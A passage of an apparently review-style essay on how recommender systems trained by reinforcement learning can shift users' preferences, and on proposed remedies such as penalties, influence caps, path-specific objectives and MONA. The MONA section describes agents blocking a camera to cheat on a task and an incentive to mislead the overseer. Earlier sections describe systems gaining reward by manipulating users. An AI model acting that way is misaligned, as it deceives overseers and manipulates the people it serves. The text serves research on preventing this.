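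Ranking by people's stated wishes has a drawback too. When Milli and colleagues picked the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see, anger and partisanship fell, but mainly because tweets from the other side disappeared. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed at about the same level.

A 2026 analysis of X, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, suggests one way engagement can be a poor signal of what users want. Democrats often reply to posts that offend their values, and the algorithm counts the replies as engagement and shows them more such posts. No experiment has yet tested this explanation, but it would explain how a feed could drift away from what a person wants while engagement rises. Someone with only the logs might conclude that the person's tastes had changed.

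### What these experiments can miss

The experiments lasted between 23 minutes and a few months, but people use these services for years. A small weekly effect could add up or fade over that time. Milli and colleagues recorded how people felt right after reading each tweet, so their results don't measure lasting attitudes. Luo and colleagues show that an intervention can have the opposite effect from the one its designers expected, and that total use can take weeks to return to normal.

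Random assignment also assumes that treating one person doesn't affect anyone else, which is rarely quite true on a platform. The Chinese recommender learned from all its users together, so some of what it learned from the treated group probably reached the control group and made the measured difference too small. People who write posts also respond to incentives. If a ranking rewards angry posts, they may write more of them, which makes the chronological feed used for comparison angrier too. An experiment that changes a few thousand feeds can't detect this effect, because both groups read posts by the same people.

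Averages can hide a small group of people who change a lot. Suppose 2% of the participants on the imitation YouTube moved halfway across the attitude scale and nobody else moved. The average would shift by 0.01, half the smallest effect the experiments could reliably detect. On a service with a billion users, the same 2% would be twenty million people. Liu and colleagues looked for differences by age, education, political interest and YouTube use and found none, but they acknowledge that they could have missed a small, highly susceptible group. In its test, Facebook did single out the people with the heaviest exposure, who are the most likely to be susceptible, but it didn't survey them.

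### No test of the horizon

None of these experiments isolates the effect of training a recommender for a long horizon. Algorithmic and chronological feeds differ in their sources, order and objective, so comparing them can't separate the effects of each. The experiments with rearranged feeds on X and menus on the imitation YouTube tested the effects of changing the content itself, regardless of what system might have selected it. Ie and colleagues' test on YouTube's homepage comes closest, but it measured only engagement, not tastes or opinions.

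The clearest effect on opinions probably came from a ranking algorithm that was close to myopic. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked each tweet by predicting ten kinds of response to it, such as replying or staying for at least two minutes. If X still ranked tweets this way that summer, its algorithm changed people's views on Ukraine and Trump without any incentive to do so.

A direct test would randomly assign people to two recommenders that differed only in the discount factor, and run both recommenders for several months. Researchers would survey participants about their tastes and opinions before and after, and end the experiment with a post-period like Google's. A large platform could do this with its existing A/B testing tools, but none seems to have published such an experiment.

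## Forecasting and penalising preference shifts before deployment

A field experiment can reveal what a recommender does to its users only after the recommender has done it. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed that a company should first forecast how a new recommender would change people's preferences, using records it already has, and then train the recommender to avoid changes that look suspicious. Their procedure has four steps:

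1. Train a model of users on logs of the lists that earlier recommenders showed and the items that people chose from them.
2. Let the new recommender serve simulated users based on this model, and record how their preferences change.
3. Compare these preferences with others that the designers consider safe.
4. Add the comparison to the recommender's training objective.

### A model of users learned from logs

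Carroll and colleagues train a neural network to learn how users' tastes change, whereas the models of boredom, drift and breaks use rules written by hand. As in Dean and Morgenstern's model, preferences and items are vectors, and an item's value to the user is the cosine of the angle between its vector and the user's preference vector.

Logs record choices but not preferences. The network takes everything a user has seen and chosen so far and outputs a probability for each preference the user might have at the next step. A fixed formula, the *choice model*, then turns preferences into choices:

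- chance of choosing an item is proportional to (its share of the list) × e^(β × value)

Here β measures how consistently people choose what they like. If β is 0, their preferences do not affect their choices. Training adjusts the network until the choices implied by its predicted preferences match those in the logs.

A simulation can forecast the effect of a new recommender before any real user tries it. At each step, the network predicts a simulated user's preferences, the recommender picks a list, and the choice model produces a choice. The simulation then adds the list and the choice to the user's history and repeats the process. The forecast is the average over many such runs.

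The comparison in the third step requires estimating what the same person would prefer by now if another recommender had served them from the beginning. One network estimates the person's original preferences from their later choices. Another then simulates how those preferences would have changed under the other recommender.

All of this depends on the choice model. Suppose a list contains equal amounts of two items and a user picks the first twice as often as the second. The formula then requires β times the difference in value to be about 0.69. The same clicks therefore imply a difference in value of 0.69 if β is 1, but only 0.17 if β is 4. Someone who wrongly assumed that β was fixed could also mistake a user who had become more decisive for one whose tastes had changed.

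Carroll and colleagues consider such an assumption almost unavoidable. When they gave the network a somewhat inaccurate choice model, its preference estimates remained close to the best achievable, but larger inaccuracies made them worse. The inaccurate model also predicted choices less well, which a company could notice in its own data. The company would not get this warning if two choice models implied the same clicks, as in the example.

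### Safe preferences and the penalty

The method defines a few *safe shifts*, changes in a person's tastes that the designers trust, and treats large departures from them as suspicious, because it would be very hard to define every undesirable change. Carroll and colleagues use two safe shifts.

One baseline for judging preference shifts is the user's starting preferences. The paper calls this very crude, since it makes any change suspect. The other baseline is the user's *natural preference shifts*, meaning how their tastes would develop without interference. Ideally, this would describe a person who could take in everything available and choose freely. The paper approximates this by simulating how the user's tastes would develop under random recommendations.

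The measure of departure compares the items the user chose under the new recommender with each standard:

- D = total value of the chosen items under the user's actual preferences − their total value under the safe preferences

The penalised objective is then

- engagement − ν₁ × D(starting preferences) − ν₂ × D(natural preferences)

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalties. Let E, S and N be the total values of the chosen items under the user's actual, starting and natural preferences. E is the engagement, so the objective equals

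- (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)E + ν₁S + ν₂N

If both weights are one third, the penalised objective is the average of E, S and N, which matches the equal weighting used in the experiment. In effect, three versions of the user rate the same items: the person they have become, the person they were, and the person they would have become under random recommendations. An item that the first values at 1 and the other two value at 0 adds 1 to ordinary engagement but only a third to the penalised objective.

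The penalty therefore applies to what people choose, so someone's preferences could change a great deal without any penalty, as long as the items they chose would have suited them equally well before the change.

### Ten thousand simulated histories

Nobody can directly observe a real person's true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. Each user's preference is a direction on a circle, starting around 130°. These preferences then change by a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people adopt preferences they expect to be able to satisfy. The users also expect future lists to exaggerate the mix of items in the current one, so if a list is 60% one kind of item and 40% another, they expect 77% and 23%.

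The researchers deliberately gave the recommender an incentive to change users' preferences. They made users choose most consistently at two points on the circle, 80° (where β is 1) and especially 270° (where β is 4). Consistent users pick the items they like best, which raises engagement, so the recommender gains by moving users toward either point. A user at 270° is 140° from the usual starting point, where an item that now suits them perfectly would have had a value of −0.77 to them.

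Recommenders that chose their lists largely at random generated 10,000 histories of ten steps each, 7,500 of which were used to train the user model. The new recommenders could choose among six kinds of list and had a discount factor of either 0.99 or 0. All the figures below use the simulated users' true preferences, and the last column is for a recommender trained only on the learned user model.

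| Measure | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised, trained in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement (E) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 | 5.48 |
| Value under starting preferences (S) | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 | 5.61 |
| Value under natural preferences (N) | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 | 4.43 |
| Combined score | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 | 15.52 |

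Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one but had a much lower combined score. It moved users' tastes far from where they began and concentrated them in one region. The myopic recommender shifted tastes in the same way, but less strongly. Under random recommendations, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted towards the other attractor.

The penalty raised the long-horizon recommender's combined score from 6.33 to 16.05, which isn't surprising, since the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that score. More informatively, engagement itself fell by 30%, to less than the myopic recommender achieved without a penalty. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but few companies would accept it, since YouTube and Kuaishou reported live-test gains of less than 1% as successes. A smaller penalty would presumably reduce the loss,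 but it would also prevent less of the preference shift.

The penalised recommender also scored higher under users' starting preferences (6.21) than under their actual ones (5.28), which means it was serving tastes they had partly left behind. Because D is negative in this case, the objective rewarded it for this. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nobody wants a system that tries to keep preferences static, and including natural preferences in the objective only partly prevents the recommender from doing that.

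The result most relevant to practice is the 15.52 achieved by the recommender trained in simulation. A company couldn't responsibly let a recommender learn by trial and error which ways of changing real people are harmful, and this recommender did nearly as well without any contact with the true users.

The learned model was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. It estimated a combined score of 8.91 for the unpenalised long-horizon recommender, whose true score was 6.33. For an unpenalised recommender trained in simulation, it estimated 7.17 when the true score was 3.36. It also estimated that both had a positive value under natural preferences, when the true values were negative. One likely reason is that recommenders choosing at random rarely push a user in the same direction for ten steps, so the logs contained few examples of the effects. The model still ranked the penalised recommenders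 well above the unpenalised ones, so it could help a company choose between candidates. But a company that rejected only recommenders with a negative estimate would have approved both harmful ones.

The experiment is good evidence that the method can detect and reduce preference shifts, but not that real recommenders cause them, because Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to shift preferences. They also expect real preferences to depend on beliefs about the world, which would take much more data to model.

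### No neutral baseline

Even a perfect forecast of how preferences will shift would not settle which baseline to compare it with. In the experiment, every kind of item was equally common, so a random list favoured none of them. On a real service, a random list reflects what people have uploaded, which depends partly on what earlier recommenders promoted.

Other baselines have similar problems. Studies of how algorithms amplify content have used chronological feeds, rival recommenders or no platform at all, and Carroll and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers still dispute which is best. The algorithm can also affect a chronological feed. On X, people who had recently used the algorithm had more conservative posts in their chronological feeds because they had followed new accounts.

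A user's starting preferences are only those they had when the log began, and earlier recommendations may already have shaped them. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes the more general point that a repeated choice may reflect an existing preference, earlier exposure or both. It extends this to AI assistants, whose previous replies may influence what a user asks for next.

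These are partly problems of measurement. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues set them aside by assuming the system knows exactly how a person's evaluations can change and what changes them. They then ask what the system should optimise, and find no satisfactory general answer.

### Bob before and after

Their framework is the *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, has a single reward function. The dynamic version adds the person's *cognitive state*, meaning whatever affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change the cognitive state. The same action can therefore have different ratings, depending on which cognitive state is used to evaluate it.

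Bob, the man whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, has two cognitive states:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he naturally is | 10 | −100 |
| Bob once converted | −100 | 100 |

Showing Bob conspiracy theories converts him or keeps him converted, while doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob would want the system never to show him this material, but once converted he would want it always to. Carroll and colleagues call such a case *normatively ambiguous* because no policy is best according to every version of the person.

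If the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step, converting him produces a higher total than doing nothing when the horizon is at least three steps, because the totals over H steps are 100H − 200 and 10H respectively. With an infinite horizon, converting him produces a higher total if the discount factor is above 0.55. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning optimise roughly this kind of sum, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

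Having the natural Bob rate conversion much lower than −100, to reflect how bad he thinks it is, would not solve the problem, because the converted Bob could raise his own ratings in response, and the natural Bob could lower his again, without end. Adding up ratings from different versions of a person also assumes that they use the same scale, which is doubtful. In another of the paper's examples, a person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but after being influenced rates inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both versions prefer inaction by 5 points, yet over three steps inaction earns 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 45. The system would therefore influence the person against the wishes of both versions, because the influenced version gives higher ratings.

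### Locking in the starting point

The alternative is to let the person's initial self rate everything. This protects Bob if he starts in his natural state, because every conspiracy theory then reduces the reward by 100. But if he is already converted when the system learns his preferences, the best policy is to keep him converted. If he later returned to his natural state by chance, the system would convert him again over his objections. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob for his preferences again from time to time wouldn't necessarily help, since the converted Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories.

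Optimising for a user's starting preferences can also create an incentive to change the user. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, though he would be unhappy as one. A system that serves his starting ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even after he comes to hate it.

The penalised objective from 2022 combines ratings under Bob's actual preferences, his starting preferences and the preferences he would naturally have. If he starts in his natural state, each conspiracy theory shown after his conversion gains 100 under his actual preferences but loses 100 under each of the other two, so the system does not convert him. If he starts out converted, his actual and starting preferences both favour conspiracy theories, and only his natural preferences oppose them after the first step, so the system keeps him converted.

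### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose ratings count. The table shows the result of each rule for Bob, starting in his natural state, and for Derek. All results except those for myopic reward use a horizon of several steps.

| Rule | Whose ratings count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
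| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him | Encourages him until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would be without the system | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, using only policies that leave the natural course of their evaluations unchanged | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
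| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Privileged reward | A version that the designer selects | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Final reward is intuitively appealing because people often judge an experience best in hindsight, but it also gives the system the most freedom to manipulate them. Even with a horizon of one step, it favours converting Bob, because the converted Bob will rate his conversion at 100.

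ParetoUD, the researchers' own proposal, accepts a policy only if every reachable version of the person rates it at least as high as inaction. Among these policies, it picks one for which no alternative is better for one version without being worse for another. This allows some useful influence. For example, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst, so ParetoUD lets the system persuade Taylor to choose either one.

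In most cases, someone objects to the change. Diana's example has the same numbers as Bob's, but she is tired on her couch and the system nudges her to exercise, whereas Bob is nudged towards conspiracy theories. Under ParetoUD, Diana therefore stays on the couch, as she does under every other rule in the table that protects Bob, except possibly privileged reward. Privileged reward lets a designer favour the energetic Diana and the natural Bob, but the designer has to judge whom to favour, because the numbers don't settle it. The rule can also fail in the same way as initial reward, because privileging Derek's ambition would make him a miserable poet.

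Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must choose between caution that often means doing nothing and explicit judgements about which influence is acceptable. Their tiny examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often the rules would fail with real people. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a complete theory of changing selves.

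### Why the horizon can't settle the matter

Designers could instead keep the rating rule and shorten the horizon. This certainly prevents some influence, because a system that needs five steps to change someone's mind can't learn to do it from four-step episodes. Other kinds of influence remain possible but stop being worthwhile, as Bob's conversion does at a horizon of two.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a converse for people who have two possible reward functions and, once changed, never change back. Suppose that, in the long run, the average real-time reward per step is higher by some fixed margin after the change than under any policy that avoids it. Then, with a long enough horizon, every optimal policy changes the person, however strongly the person objects beforehand. The initial loss of reward is finite, while the gain keeps growing. If the change loses 1,000 units of reward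 at first and gains 0.1 per step afterwards, the gains make up for the loss after 10,000 steps.

By contrast, a longer horizon discourages clickbait. But a learner whose episodes end at a fixed time may still serve clickbait at the last step, when losing the user's trust can no longer reduce its reward. A learner that always plans a few steps ahead doesn't have this problem.

The same kind of influence can earn less than inaction over short and long horizons but more over intermediate ones. In one of the paper's constructed examples, inaction earns 1 per step. Changing the person takes two steps that earn −10 each, and the following steps earn 9, 8, 7 and so on as the benefit wears off.

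| Horizon | Total with influence | Total with inaction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

Influence is worthwhile only at horizons from 6 to 15. A designer would therefore create an incentive to change the person by lengthening the horizon from 5 to 10 or by shortening it from 20 to 10. A real service can influence people in many ways at once, each with its own thresholds. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait and thereby gives the recommender an incentive to encourage addiction.

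It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. Suppose a recommender predicts total watch time for the rest of the session after each candidate video, and always shows the video with the highest prediction. It makes one choice at a time and does no explicit planning. But its prediction is an estimate of a Q-value under the policy that produced the data, and picking the highest estimate improves on that policy. If the company repeatedly retrains the recommender on the new data, it is doing policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method. If the estimates are accurate and conditions are stable, the recommender approaches the best policy for the whole session. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube used session watch time in this way in 2016. The effective horizon of such a system is the period its measure of success covers.

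### Capping influence

A penalty puts a price on influence, and enough extra engagement can cover the price. A cap doesn't allow this trade. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose one as part of a broader framework that treats alignment as the regulation of how AI systems change people's preferences. They let Δ(t) be the distance at step t between a person's expected preferences under the system and under a baseline policy. The system may use only policies that satisfy two conditions:

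- the sum of Δ(t) over all steps is at most B, the influence budget
- Δ(t) is at most δ at every step

The gap from the baseline counts against the budget at every step, not only when it opens. If a system moves someone's taste by 0.1 in the first week and it stays there, a budget of 1 runs out after ten weeks. Lasting changes therefore use up far more of the budget than passing ones, and a longer horizon needs a larger budget.

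As Kanwal and Tran define it, the second condition limits the size of the gap, though they intend it to limit the speed of change. With δ at 0.1, the system may open the whole permitted gap in a single step. To limit the speed, they would need to cap how much Δ grows from one step to the next.

Using expected preferences creates another loophole. In De Pasquale and colleagues' example, a recommender drives two people's opinions apart, from 0.45 and 0.55 to about 0.16 and 0.84, while their average stays at 0.5. If the baseline left opinions unchanged, a company that knew only that a user was equally likely to be either person would calculate a Δ of zero, and the recommender would use none of its budget. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes instead of their average would close the loophole.

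The framework still needs a baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They concede that a baseline without intervention is inadequate if someone's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence, because a tight cap would then preserve the harm. They report no experiments and don't specify B, δ or the measure of distance. A company would also have to estimate Δ with a learned model of users, and the 2022 model's predictions were least accurate for the recommenders that changed people most.

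Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD because inaction always passes its test, which means that in practice it would often recommend doing nothing. They combine the cap with other conditions meant to separate good influence from bad. One requires the person to endorse the outcome at the end, but Bob would do so once converted. Another forbids the system from increasing factual error in the beliefs that a person's preferences depend on. This could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, because conspiracy theories would make Bob's beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to exercise needn't mislead Diana. Applying the condition would require a reliable standard of factual accuracy, and the condition wouldn't help with changes of taste that involve no factual error, such as Derek's.

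## Objectives that ignore the route through the user

A system that faces a penalty or a cap on preference shifts has a reason to control people's preferences, if only to keep them near a baseline. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt propose an objective intended to avoid giving the system that reason. It rewards the system for all the effects of its actions except those that pass through the user's preferences.

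### Delicate and stable states

They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. With a person's political beliefs, for example, there may be no acceptable way to rank them, or the designers may not trust themselves to write the ranking down. Sometimes the law rules out a reward, as with share prices, which a trading system must not manipulate. The rest of the world is *robust*. For instance, a video service knows what network capacity costs and can safely let its recommender economise on it.

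Removing the incentive to influence a delicate state makes a system safe only if the state is also *stable*, meaning that unintended effects on it are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but can stay shut when someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet.

They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and others try to influence them in many directions. The experiment on X gives some reason to doubt this, since X's algorithm was probably close to myopic and still measurably changed some users' views on policy.

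### The path-specific objective

The method scores each action in a partly imaginary scenario:

1. Choose a default, such as showing items at random.
2. Predict how the user's preferences would evolve under the default.
3. For each available action, predict everything else that would follow from it, but let the preferences evolve as in step 2.
4. Take the action with the highest total reward in this scenario.

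The score of an action is therefore

- expected total reward if the system takes the action, but the user's preferences evolve as they would under the default

In the earlier example with items A and B, if the default leaves the user unchanged, the objective leaves out B's effect on A's later reward. Opening with B then scores 1.5 over three steps instead of 2.1. Showing A throughout scores 1.8, so the system shows A.

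The system scores every action using the same preferences, so no causal path runs from the action through those preferences to the reward, and the system can't raise its score by changing the user. It also gains nothing by keeping the user's preferences fixed, whereas it might under a penalty for changing them. The prediction in step 2 must not use anything the action affects, because that would restore the causal path.

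### Pushing someone into the river

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate the objective with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The delicate state is the position of a person standing on the shorter of two paths, beside a river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
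| Push | Reward 0, person falls in | Reward 0, no change |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short way and earns 10. The path-specific agent scores its options as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does. Pushing and then taking the short way scores 0 under that assumption, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1.

The researchers also score both agents with a penalty of 11 for pushing, although neither agent's objective included that penalty. The ordinary agent's total falls to −1, while the path-specific agent's stays at 1. They concede that the designers could have added the penalty to the objective in this simple case, but their method is for delicate states where nobody knows what to penalise.

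In another version, the agent takes a random action one time in ten, so it sometimes pushes the person by accident. After an accidental push, it deliberately takes the short way, because the person is in the river whatever it does next. On average, it earns 1.43 without the penalty and 0.9 with it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt consider this kind of flexibility often desirable, since the agent adapts to changes it didn't cause on purpose.

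Such flexibility can both help and harm a recommender's users. A recommender that always scored actions by the user's current preferences would have no incentive to turn Bob, the man in Carroll and colleagues' example who dislikes conspiracy theories, into a conspiracy theorist. But if Bob became one for some other reason, or as a side effect of a recommendation, it would recommend more conspiracy content to him.

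### Why experiments can't measure the score

The scenario in step 3 never occurs, because someone who watches a video has the tastes that result from watching it, not the tastes they would have had after watching something else. Experiments can still estimate the score when only one step matters, but generally not over several steps.

*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives the conditions under which experiments can identify an effect that runs only along chosen paths. The difficulty arises when an action changes something that affects the reward along both a chosen path and an excluded one.

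Suppose half of a service's users would subscribe to a channel after watching a certain video, and half would subscribe after watching the default video. Subscribing gives users access to the channel, which should count toward the video's score, and a taste for its subject, which shouldn't. Users click on the channel's next video only if they have both the access and the taste. The path-specific score combines the access users would have after the first video with the taste they would have after the default. The first video's score is therefore the share of users who would subscribe in both cases.

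The score is 50% if the same people would subscribe after either video, and 0 if entirely different people would. An experiment can't tell these possibilities apart, because each user watches only one video. Assuming the two responses are independent would give 25%, but the experiment couldn't confirm that assumption either. In a simulator, designers can show each simulated user both videos in separate runs and count how many subscribe both times.

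*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) uses a mobile game to show that a model learned from logs can fail for a related reason. To sell weapons, the game chooses which opponents new players face. A new player who loses to a strong opponent with an expensive mace overrates the mace and buys one. The designers therefore want the system to ignore how its choices affect players' ranking of the weapons. But players who face the mace also learn how to fight with one, and the designers have not marked this knowledge as delicate.

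In the game's records, the ranking and the knowledge always change together. The objective depends on what players would buy if they had learned about maces but still ranked the weapons as before, and no such player exists. A model that attributes the purchases to the ranking predicts that such players would buy a cheaper sword, so the objective works. The records are equally well fitted by a model that attributes the purchases to the knowledge, but it predicts that such players would buy the mace, so the system keeps choosing the same opponents.

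One of the researchers whose proposal Armstrong and Gorman criticise replied that the lack of a control incentive was never meant to rule out side effects. Armstrong and Gorman are objecting to more than side effects, because in their example the system behaves just as if it were manipulating the player on purpose. The problem could easily arise on a news service, where a political article may change readers' opinions and also teach them who the politicians are.

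### Choosing the default

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three ways to predict the preferences used for scoring.

| Method | Preferences used for scoring | What the designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Those that a trusted policy would lead to | A good simulation of the whole system |
| State baseline | Those given by a rule for how preferences usually change | Knowledge of how they change naturally |
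| Fixed state | The present or starting ones | A record of them, and little natural change |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled of the three and the other two useful approximations. For example, if a child will soon outgrow cartoons whatever the service does, a fixed state would lead the service to overvalue the cartoons it might show next year, while a good policy or state baseline would account for the change.

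All three remove the control incentive even if the prediction is wrong. An error in the predicted preferences is the same for every action, so it may lead to poor recommendations, but it doesn't reward the system for changing anyone's preferences. The choice of default therefore matters less here than with Carroll and colleagues' penalty, where a badly chosen baseline can reward the system for pushing people towards it.

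### Less drift in the simulated news service

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the objective in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, using 100 random seeds and 2,000 steps. They treated readers' interests as delicate but their loyalty as robust, because they assumed that a service may fairly win loyal readers by serving them well.

The recommenders still learned from readers' actual clicks, and the new objective applied only to population-based training, the outer loop that had revealed the incentive in the original experiments. Every ten steps, it copied the recommenders that would have done best with readers whose interests had evolved as under the default. The researchers tried three defaults:

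- readers keep their starting interests
- readers' interests evolve as they would under random recommendations
- each type of reader grows slightly fonder of its favourite topic at every step

All three reduced the drift in readers' interests by similar amounts compared with ordinary population-based training. Random recommendations, the policy baseline, did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy was about the same as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping, Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, slowed the drift at first but led to more of it in the end, because it eventually made the recommenders more accurate.

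But the simulated readers' interests still drifted. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because the readers become more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows them the same topics more often, so their interests drift faster, whatever its incentives. In Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's terms, readers' interests are not stable in this simulation, so removing the incentive doesn't make the system safe.

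Carroll and colleagues chose their broader definition of an incentive so that it would also cover side effects that every optimal policy has.

As the researchers intended, the mix of readers also changed about as quickly as before. The recommenders therefore still had an incentive to drive away readers who were hard to predict, one of Krueger and colleagues' original concerns. Whether a service should treat loyalty as robust is partly a moral question. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that deciding what is delicate is ethically complicated, and that beliefs and other psychological states may be hard to observe.

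### Frozen preference models

Everitt, Carey and colleagues had already proposed a simpler way to remove the incentive. A company trains a separate model to predict which posts a user would click on, then freezes it and rewards the recommender for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. Changing the user's opinions no longer increases the reward, because the frozen model doesn't change with them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt treat this as a case of their fixed-state method.

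A comment on Armstrong and Gorman's post gives the example of a service that suggests up to five posts in a row to a user, who leaves at the first one they don't click on. The chance of a click is 50% for a post about cats and 40% for a first post about pandas. Anyone who clicks on a panda post becomes so fond of pandas that they click on every later one.

| Plan | Actual clicks | Clicks predicted by the frozen model |
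|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts | 2.00 | 0.66 |

A recommender that maximises predicted clicks shows cats, even though showing pandas would maximise actual clicks. It gives up half the possible clicks, and many users might have been glad to discover pandas.

Frozen models become less accurate as people develop new interests on their own. Updating the model from time to time can fix this, but it can also bring back the incentive. Suppose everyone in a group of users saw the first of the five panda posts, and 40% also saw the other four. On average, each user saw 2.6 panda posts and clicked on 2 of them. A new model that ignores the order of the posts would predict a 77% chance of a click on a panda post, compared with 50% for cats. The recommender would then switch to pandas, because the model now includes the effect of earlier recommendations on users' tastes.

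Everitt, Carey and colleagues warn against this and suggest training the model to predict clicks on each post as if it were offered alone. As the comment points out, learning from only one post per user would work but would leave far less data.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) objects more generally that the original causal diagram can miss an incentive to influence users. If the recommender's model of the user is learned from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change that model, and with it the recommender's policy. The system therefore adapts to how its recommendations influence people, which is a sign of goal-directed influence. Two systems with the same diagram can differ in this respect, depending on where their user models came from.

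### MONA: a short horizon with approval

A horizon of one step is another simple way to withhold the incentive, and it doesn't require a model of anyone's preferences. But it ignores every later effect of an action, including the loyalty that a service earns by recommending well. Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA, is a way to restore some foresight. Farquhar later led the Google DeepMind team that introduced it in 2025. At each step, the agent maximises

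- immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the actual consequences. Farquhar and colleagues list human ratings, hand-written rules and other AI models as possible sources of approval.

Items A and B have immediate rewards of 0.6 and 0.3. An overseer who recognised B as the dry first lecture of a good course might give it an approval of 0.5, bringing its total to 0.8, and the agent would show it. If B were propaganda, the overseer could give it no approval, and the agent would show A. MONA uses the overseer's judgement to distinguish the two cases, which can't be done from later clicks.

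Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to show that a MONA agent has no control incentive over later states and rewards. It still has a control incentive over the overseer's approval, so it may gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. They prove that MONA can find the best policy if the approval is ideal. If the approval instead measures how well an expert would do after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

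MONA was the myopic method in the two-step experiments with language models described earlier. A third experiment allowed longer plans. An agent on a small grid earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could push in a second box by blocking the camera's view.

Farquhar and colleagues varied both the horizon and the quality of the approval in this environment. With perfect approval, an agent with a horizon of one step pushed in a single box, as intended, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons led to good performance without cheating.

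### Where the approval comes from

The protection weakens as approval depends more on outcomes. In the safest option Farquhar and colleagues describe, overseers ask whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. This option is also the most restrictive, so the researchers expect that overseers will often do better to predict how useful an action will be when the agent continues the task.

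A more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market, lets the agent use cleverer plans but is riskier. Traders might foresee that a manipulative action will earn a high reward, and bid accordingly, without telling anyone why. If the approval is based on observing the action's real consequences, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

A video service could easily make this mistake. Asking editors to judge in advance whether a video is worth a viewer's time is slow and expensive, so the service might instead train a model on its logs to predict how often each viewer will return over the next month, and use the prediction as approval. The recommender would then have an effective horizon of a month, even though it optimised one step at a time.

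Nathan Heath's *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) replaced the perfect overseer in the grid experiment with learned ones. Two simple classifiers estimated the chance that an action belonged to the intended behaviour and the chance that it belonged to cheating, and the approval was the difference between these estimates. The best agent trained this way never cheated but seldom did the task.

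This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most configurations only once. He notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. With longer training, the agents might learn the task or start blocking the camera. He proposes recommenders as a future test, and expects the main difficulty to be designing an approval signal that captures real value to users instead of engagement.

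### What MONA gives up

A MONA agent will usually earn less measured reward than one trained over the full horizon, because it doesn't learn good strategies that its overseer can't appreciate in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder and only later understood that it was brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and suggested better monitoring instead. They intended MONA for future systems whose plans people can't reliably evaluate.

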